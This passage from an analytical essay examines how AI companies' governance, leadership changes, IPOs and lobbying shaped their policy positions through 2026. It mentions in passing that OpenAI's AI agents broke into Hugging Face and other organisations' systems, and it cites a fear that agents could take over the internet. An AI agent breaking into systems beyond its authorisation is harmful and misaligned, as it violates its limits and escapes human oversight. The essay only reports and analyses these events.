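Fried contrasts OpenAI, which had to work around its early decision to be a nonprofit, with Anthropic, whose founders could have chosen any structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, attributes it to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good. So if Anthropic publishes more than its rivals, the cause could be the trust or the people who thought of it. The founders' departure would be a better test, because the trust would then have to work without them.

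The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It has five seats, held by trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to the trust's designers, large, long-standing stockholders may sue the trustees to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift* points out that these stockholders would have little reason to sue over a product that was unsafe and profitable.

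Until Anthropic listed its shares, a supermajority of stockholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter expected this "kill switch" to make the trustees cautious about defying investors. The listing changed how votes were distributed, as Lichtenberg explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

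| Class of share | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

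Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. The Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote even if they give away almost all of those shares. They lose that majority only after the number of co-founders in the group has stayed below three for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic meant the extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to help protect its founders from outside shareholders.

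The trust can still be overruled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as giving that power to the founders and employees acting together. If that is right, the power has passed from investors to the people who work at Anthropic. The argument in *Amoral Drift* would make this a concern, because employees with shares could profit from overruling a cautious trust. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it, since the remaining 20% was worth about $5 billion to each of them at the price when trading opened.

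Amazon and Google may have influence over Anthropic even without votes. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of which depends on milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Both companies also supply it with computing power. A partner in that position could delay a payment or offer worse terms, but it is unknown whether either company has used this leverage to change Anthropic's position on a bill. Investors who care about a bill can also fund political campaigns directly.

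### What Anthropic's listing disclosed

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI did the same a week later (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). The public can't read a confidential filing to the SEC until the company releases it. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. That day, in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, Primack (2026) expected the company to list before OpenAI.

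In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because the company must balance their interests against humanity's. Before its shares began trading on 19 November, the company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Demand was evidently strong, but nobody knows what an otherwise identical company would have been worth without the duty to balance those interests.

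The clearest gains in disclosure concern control and money. Anthropic had never published the full details of how investors could abolish the trust, but its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what and warns investors that the structure is "novel". Mowshowitz's summary of the finances gives $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Those commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Commitments that large would give anyone running the company a strong reason to keep releasing products.

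They would also have a strong reason not to slow down alone. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic tells investors that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to slow AI development need to apply to the whole industry. This is consistent with its February 2026 decision to weaken its promise to pause training.

The listing may have done less to improve disclosure about safety. Lichtenberg notes that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and securities law now gives Anthropic a reason to word such statements carefully. But Mowshowitz complains that the warnings about existential risk are brief and that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz writes often about these dangers and may expect more than a prospectus normally contains. Still, the criticism is consistent with Allmendinger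 and colleagues' finding that companies' filings mostly describe risks to the companies themselves.

It is too early to know whether public ownership will change what Anthropic publishes for readers other than investors. If its system cards become shorter or vaguer over the next year, caution about shareholder lawsuits would be one plausible reason. If OpenAI goes public with Altman still in charge, it would be a second case of a company changing owners while keeping its chief executive.

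### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Designating a supplier a supply-chain risk lets the Pentagon exclude it from contracts and can stop other contractors from using its products in their defence work.

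Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

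If the August ruling survives, a government may choose another supplier but may not punish a company for what it says about how its technology should be used. The September ruling shows how much the government can still do if it presents its decision as a matter of security.

Anthropic kept its position at a financial cost of uncertain size. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $200 million about every 26 hours, so the Pentagon contract alone would be a small loss. Losing business from other defence contractors could cost far more.

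Anthropic's leaders may have resisted the financial incentive because they believed the limits were right, or because they thought the company's reputation with customers and staff was worth more than the contract. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may prefer a supplier that doesn't abandon its terms under pressure, and its researchers could easily find work elsewhere. After OpenAI's crisis, any chief executive in the industry would be wary of angering staff. If reputation was the reason, a different leader of Anthropic might well have made the same choice.

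Anthropic's persistence after losing in court could reflect its leaders' strong convictions or their fear that giving in would look worse than never having taken a stand. Comparing Anthropic with the other three contractors wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the companies differ in their customers and staff as well as their leaders.

The same leaders did give way to competitive pressure that year, when they weakened the promise to pause training. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing alone, whereas it kept that place after refusing the Pentagon's terms. The company may have acted on its leaders' convictions except when doing so would have put it too far behind its competitors.

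Anthropic's founders did not have the protection of their Class F votes when Hegseth sanctioned the company, so those votes can't explain the refusal. The dispute also didn't stop Anthropic from raising money, since its record listing came less than two months after the appeals court ruled against the company. A developer that depended on the Pentagon for half its revenue would have found refusing much harder, whoever ran it.

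## What changed when AI companies changed their leaders?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have kept the same chief executives throughout the political fights over AI, except for a few days in November 2023 after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The people who changed were a level lower, among heads of policy and safety staff. These changes are weaker tests of whether leaders matter than a new chief executive would be, because the same chief executive approved both the old policy and the new one and probably chose the successor.

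### OpenAI's head of policy

Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official, ran OpenAI's policy work when ChatGPT came out. Chris Lehane took over in August 2024. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, and set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that he had also advised Altman during the board crisis and joined OpenAI in another post in early 2024. A former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI moved Makanju to a lesser role against her will. OpenAI would not discuss personnel.

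Under Makanju, OpenAI courted policymakers. In May 2023 she sat behind Altman at a Senate hearing where he proposed that the government license companies that develop large language models, a proposal he has since retreated from. The company was less keen on regulation in private. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act, partly by arguing that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as high-risk.

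After Lehane took over, OpenAI pressed Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 and meanwhile reportedly paused plans for more office space in San Francisco. It later sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had opposed its restructuring, including Encode. In August 2025 a new super PAC, Leading the Future, launched with $100 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Lehane helped design it on the model of Fairshake. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act.

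OpenAI says that its lawyers, not Lehane, handled the subpoenas. Many of Lapowsky's sources are anonymous, and the article discloses that its publisher and Encode share a funder, the Future of Life Institute. But OpenAI disputes who was responsible more than it disputes that its approach to opponents became tougher.

OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took the policy job, and the public record supports this, so his promotion doesn't explain the company's opposition. Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August that two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had written to the bill's sponsor the week before, saying that the company's objections did not seem sincere. News of Lehane's promotion broke on 30 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024). However, he had already been at the company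 for months and could have argued against the bill from his earlier post.

OpenAI's situation had changed as well. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal had no text, fines or starting date, so OpenAI gave up nothing by supporting the idea, whereas SB 1047 was a bill that could have become law within weeks. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047 without having changed their heads of policy, so a large developer evidently didn't need a new one to oppose the bill. Anthropic, also under stable leadership, asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

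Lehane's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's political tactics. A super PAC that attacks individual legislators is an unusual tool for a company that had relied on briefings and hearings, and Lehane had built one before. Meta and Anthropic also put money into super PACs within about six months of Leading the Future's launch. They may have been copying it, or the industry may have been turning to super PACs anyway once states began to pass laws.

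### Meta's head of policy

On 2 January 2025 Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, announced he would step down as Meta's president of global affairs. Joel Kaplan, his deputy and a former aide to President George W. Bush, replaced him. Donald Trump began his second term as president 18 days after the announcement.

Meta had made voluntary safety promises in Clegg's time, to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. But it was already wary of European rules. In September 2024 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary promise to prepare early for the AI Act. Meta did not join, though it said it might later.

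In Kaplan's second month, Meta published its first safety framework, as it had promised in Seoul. On 18 July 2025, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign the EU Code of Practice. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Kroet (2025) notes in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Meta had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI, saying it stifled innovation.

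Meta's main rivals signed all or part of the code. A week before Meta refused, OpenAI said it would sign. On the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president said his company probably would, according to Reuters' *Meta claims EU code could stifle AI Innovation* (2025). By early August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed in full. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

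The new American administration makes the effects of both successions harder to judge. It was hostile to European regulation of American technology companies, and the whole industry began to talk less about safety and more about competing with China. That change could explain why Meta felt free to refuse, but not why it was the only one of these companies to refuse the whole code, since the others dealt with the same administration. A new head of policy can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI also had one, with a reputation for aggression, and it signed.

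What the companies sell may matter more. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI sell AI services to European businesses, which want suppliers that comply with the law. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, OpenAI saw signing partly as a way to expand in Europe. Meta made its money from advertising and gave its main models away, so it had fewer customers to reassure. If that was why Meta refused, Clegg would have faced the same incentives in July 2025, although he might have recommended signing part of the code, as xAI did.

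### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Next Web, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

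Not every reorganisation means less work on safety. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said that research leaders for each kind of risk reported to the head of safety. The same number of people could be doing the same tests under another name, though their authority may have changed. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former senior employee said that Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI moved out of his safety role in 2024, had at one point been the only safety-focused person there with any power.

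Some of those who left said that OpenAI was restricting what they could publish. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Brundage gave this as a reason for resigning. Kokotajlo told Fortune that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. If so, the restrictions came before at least some of the departures, and those departures were a result of the change in conduct rather than its cause.

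OpenAI's published record in the following year doesn't show a clear break. The company still scored higher than the other fifteen in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, which covered documents up to the end of 2024. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. That spring Google, which had not lost its safety leaders, published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model.

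OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that April. Zhu traced the changes to its existing commitments and found that nearly all of them weakened the commitments. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 also mostly weakened its commitments, even though its leaders had stayed and it had gained safety researchers from OpenAI, including Leike. So although OpenAI's changes look like what would happen after the people who cared most about the commitments had left, a lack of safety staff can't be the main reason companies weaken their promises.

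Staff had little success in changing OpenAI's position on SB 1047. In early September 2024, a group of them signed an open letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff they were free to sign, but the company kept opposing the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Lapowsky's source saw the episode as a sign of a growing divide between OpenAI's researchers and its policy team.

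Staff had more success when they spoke publicly about their own treatment. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Within about a week OpenAI abandoned the threat and began releasing former staff from the promise. In June current and former employees of several AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risks, which VentureBeat printed in full. SB 53 later gave some legal protection to employees who report catastrophic risks, so the staff may have had more influence on legislators than on their employers.

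### The letter that a chief executive signed

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The request had 1,134 signatures that day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later had 1,171. At least 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

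The signatories included junior researchers, but also Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because some managers signed it, the letter is poor evidence that staff influenced their managers. It also gives a structural explanation for the companies' behaviour, which is that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own.

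In September a single employee drew far more attention. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that people who left earlier had given similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed.

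On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and other chief executives soon supported the idea (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Also on 12 September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

Coxon probably affected the timing of all this more than the content, since Amodei had already signed the July letter and OpenAI had spent the summer explaining its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention to AI risk surging after the posts and rising further when the chief executives spoke. That attention would have made it easier for a chief executive to say something he already believed, and more embarrassing for rivals to say nothing.

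### Three dismissals and a smaller promise

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang managed safety programmes and coined the term "pacing", which the July letter used.

The three and their former employer disagree about nearly everything except that OpenAI ended their employment.

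| | The employee's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Balesni | OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety groups; he denies sharing its intellectual property | He violated clear policies on handling sensitive information |
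| Wang | She opened an executive's email by accident, through access that IT had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes | She violated clear policies on handling sensitive information |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, gave their account in a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts online. They deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. Employers often have good reasons to keep these private. Without those details,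 outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI enforced an existing rule or, as the three suspect, began punishing conduct it used to accept.

The three fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or greatly reduce outside evaluators' access. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. In an internal memo it gave to NPR, the company wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

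The prediction was half right. On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can study some internal models and training processes and publish what they find after OpenAI removes confidential information. But they have no access to the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who is not on an approved list. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said this was much less than Altman had promised in September. OpenAI said there were no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

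The programme still gives more access than OpenAI offered before September, so the dismissals did not reduce access overall. They may have narrowed the programme by removing staff who would have argued for more. Or Altman may have promised more than OpenAI's lawyers and security staff would ever have allowed. The White House Accord, which OpenAI signed in between, may also have affected the design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Anthropic had made a similar pledge first, and comparing METR's access at the two companies would show whether OpenAI's limits are unusual.

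These episodes suggest that safety staff can influence a company in several ways, some more effective than others. Their expertise gives them influence only while they are in the job, because they run the tests, write the system cards and judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Threatening to leave worked in November 2023, when nearly everyone at OpenAI did so at once and had another employer waiting, but OpenAI let its safety leaders leave in 2024 without changing course. Speaking out has produced the quickest visible results, when the facts embarrassed the company or reached legislators. It also does the most personal harm to those who do it, and a company that starts to distrust its safety staff may tell them less.

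### Did the new leaders cause the change, or did the change bring the new leaders?

Fee and colleagues looked for departures unrelated to the company's situation, and none of the cases here resembles those. OpenAI promoted Lehane when it faced its first serious state bill and was about to restructure. Meta promoted a Republican after a Republican had won the presidency but before he took office. In both cases, the company's incentives seem to have influenced whom it promoted.

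Lehane himself may still have mattered. He brought similar methods to Airbnb, the cryptocurrency industry and OpenAI, which resembles the pattern Bertrand and Schoar found in managers who change companies. OpenAI knew his methods when it hired him, so it may have hired him for them. In that case, how much he mattered depends on how many other people could have used the same methods. If a dozen Washington lobbyists could have built Leading the Future, OpenAI's incentives explain it, but if only Lehane had the contacts and experience, OpenAI needed him to act on those incentives.

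Judging by the dates, the companies probably chose their positions before they changed their policy leaders. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 before Lehane became head of policy, and Meta stayed out of the AI Pact while Clegg was still in charge. Lehane has since begun promoting state laws, provided they match. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes his plan for large states to create a national standard by adopting similar rules. That makes it unlikely that he opposes all regulation on principle.

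Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. The table shows which documents would help most and what each explanation predicts about them.

| Document | If the new leader caused the change | If the company had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first drafts on SB 1047, from early 2024 | Makanju's team proposes amendments, and opposition appears only after Lehane joins | Makanju's team already recommends opposition |
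| Meta's comments on the first draft of the EU Code, November 2024 | Clegg's team asks for changes that would let Meta sign | Clegg's team already calls the code unworkable |
| The instructions Lehane and Kaplan received on appointment | They are to continue existing policy | They are to take a harder line |
| OpenAI's draft agreements with evaluators, September 2026 | Broad access, which shrinks after the dismissals | The same limits as in November |

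The comments on the EU Code may be the easiest to obtain. The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, seven weeks before Clegg announced his departure, and asked companies for written feedback by the end of that month. The second draft followed on 19 December, and the third in March 2025, when Kaplan was Meta's head of policy. Meta's comments on the first and third drafts would show how it responded to different versions of the code under the two men.

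## Do companies change their positions when the leaders stay the same?

In 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws, and in 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. Altman ran the company each time, and Chris Lehane, its head of policy since August 2024, made the last two requests. Anthropic's demands also grew under Dario Amodei, who has led it since its founding. New leaders can't explain these changes, though the existing leaders may simply have changed their minds.

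### OpenAI's positions since 2025

In March 2025 the new Trump administration was collecting comments on a national AI strategy. OpenAI asked it to override, or *pre-empt*, state AI laws and to keep allowing models to learn from copyrighted material, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era*. OpenAI's Lehane also proposed that companies voluntarily let a federal institute test their models in return for protection from liability under state law. He said the biggest risk might now be "missing out on the opportunity" and described OpenAI's work as "intersecting with where the administration is going".

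The industry wanted Congress to ban state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip such a ban from a budget bill. By the end of the year California and New York had passed such laws. In the spring of 2026 Lehane explained a new plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. Large states would pass matching laws and so create a national standard without Congress, which he called "reverse federalism". He thought these states would regulate AI anyway, and that OpenAI could influence only what kind of rules they chose. The model was the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they stopped people from suing.

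OpenAI still wanted uniform rules with little new liability, so it was partly pursuing its old goal in a different way. But the Illinois bill it endorsed also made outside audits mandatory. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, told Politico he would have expected the company to push for a version without audits. He thought the endorsement looked like a deliberate reset, perhaps because OpenAI had realised that its earlier tactics weren't working. Calvin had little reason to flatter the company, so he is a better witness to the change than Lehane.

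In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He wrote that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement couldn't affect their wording, but it could still affect whether the governor signed them. At the same stage in 2024, OpenAI had urged him to veto SB 1047.

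| Date | What OpenAI asked for | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Federal pre-emption of state laws; voluntary testing in return for liability protection | A new administration was rewriting AI policy |
| May 2026 | Matching laws in large states, including mandatory audits in Illinois | Congress had not blocked state laws; California and New York had passed theirs |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory national safety requirements | OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems; public alarm was growing |
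| 30 November 2026 | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Companies had signed a voluntary accord, but Congress had passed nothing |

Models had improved by September, but other things had changed too. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, outside researchers had exposed the wiki episode five days before Lehane's post, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the day before the post. The midterm elections were eight weeks away, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that legislators had begun to see cracking down on AI as a way to win votes. If a company expected a law to pass whatever it did, it had good reason to help write it.

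OpenAI's position reversed twice in about three years under Altman, each time in the direction politics was already moving. If his convictions determined that position, they must have reversed twice too. He may well have changed his mind sincerely, but any other chief executive would have faced the same breach, elections and state laws.

### Endorsing a law after weakening it

Lehane's September post lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI "has supported". Calvin told Politico that the company had consistently worked to weaken SB 53, and had diluted the New York law by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to match it to California's. Both accounts can be true, because a company can lobby to weaken a bill and then support what is left. Lehane said OpenAI had been particularly successful with Hochul and California Governor Gavin Newsom. A spokesperson for Newsom denied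 that any one party had shaped his decisions.

A list of endorsements therefore exaggerates how far OpenAI moved, since the laws had also moved closer to what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is better evidence that its position changed, because that bill went beyond the Californian model OpenAI preferred. Like the Illinois bill, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, so by 2026 OpenAI had accepted part of a bill it had fought two years earlier. It may never have objected much to that part, since other provisions of SB 1047 threatened it more.

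The call for national rules is harder to judge because Lehane endorsed no particular federal bill. He said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He wanted the rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories and not to become a policy on *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Until OpenAI supports a specific bill despite provisions its lobbyists would rather change, its position resembles Altman's 2023 licensing proposal, which also had no bill attached.

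### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

Anthropic began with a more favourable view of regulation, but in July 2024 it said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It objected to creating a new state agency and to letting the state penalise companies before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then leaned in favour, though Amodei told Newsom that the company was not certain. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, and that September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

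None of this involved slowing down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. He later explained that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and that studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. But on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

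Amodei proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

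Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the idea within nine hours. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. These three and Amodei have very different histories, which can't explain why all four spoke on the same day. Either they were all reacting to the same events or the other three were responding to Amodei. The second possibility still leaves a role for leaders, because someone had to go first and we don't know whether any of the others would have.

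Amodei's stated reasons concern the technology rather than any law or investor. This case belongs with those in which neither the rules nor the leaders changed, because the state laws already existed and the same people ran the companies. An accident and faster progress led the companies to take a new position.

### Anthropic's essay and its draft bill

Five weeks later, on 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and judged Anthropic's draft much weaker. Anthropic's draft handled company security and automated AI research better, but it would have made it very hard to block a dangerous model. Both bills would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Amodei published a second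 essay on 30 November.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws such as SB 53 | Federal law overrides them | States may go further in most areas |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court, which owes it no deference | The government may block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process |
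| Outside assessors | May certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations they license test the models |

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he said that the draft put proposals from earlier in the year into legal language, and that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become policy. His account could explain why the draft omitted a slowdown, but not why it would have removed state protections that Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

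Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may be the reason. Three weeks before the leak, an appeals court had upheld one of the administration's sanctions on the company. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. The clause on courts fits that reading, because a judge who owes officials no deference would help protect the company from them. If Hashim is right, a conflict with one customer changed the text Anthropic gave legislators, while its chief executive was publicly asking for stronger rules.

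Critics of the draft may also have changed Anthropic's position. Calvin said that the bill made him "viscerally angry", and Gold's *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) described the company as on the defensive. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). He added that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Lehane had asked for the opposite in March 2025. But Amodei's essay is an outline and the October draft was legal text, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's lobbying now matches his views until we see its next draft.

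### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The essay proposes laws on risk assessment, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, the use of AI to improve AI, and the overall pace of development. The law on using AI to improve AI would make a company wait perhaps 60–90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, which he called "very substantial". Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

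David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's dominant companies obtain rules that serve them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that the costs are fixed, so large laboratories can absorb them and start-ups can't. For example, an assessment that costs $5 million would take 0.01% of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but half that of one that brings in $10 million. The strength of this objection depends on which companies the law covers. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heavier duties, and a federal law could do the same. A young company about to cross a revenue threshold would still face an obstacle.

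Anthropic's commercial position also makes critics suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for everyone to slow down. A slower race would tend to preserve its lead. But Anthropic also leaned towards SB 1047 in 2024, when it was well behind OpenAI, and critics could have accused it then of trying to hold back the leader. Because commercial self-interest could account for Anthropic's position whether it was ahead or behind, it does little to explain why Anthropic supports regulation and other companies oppose it.

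Anthropic could also be trying to avoid a harsher law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

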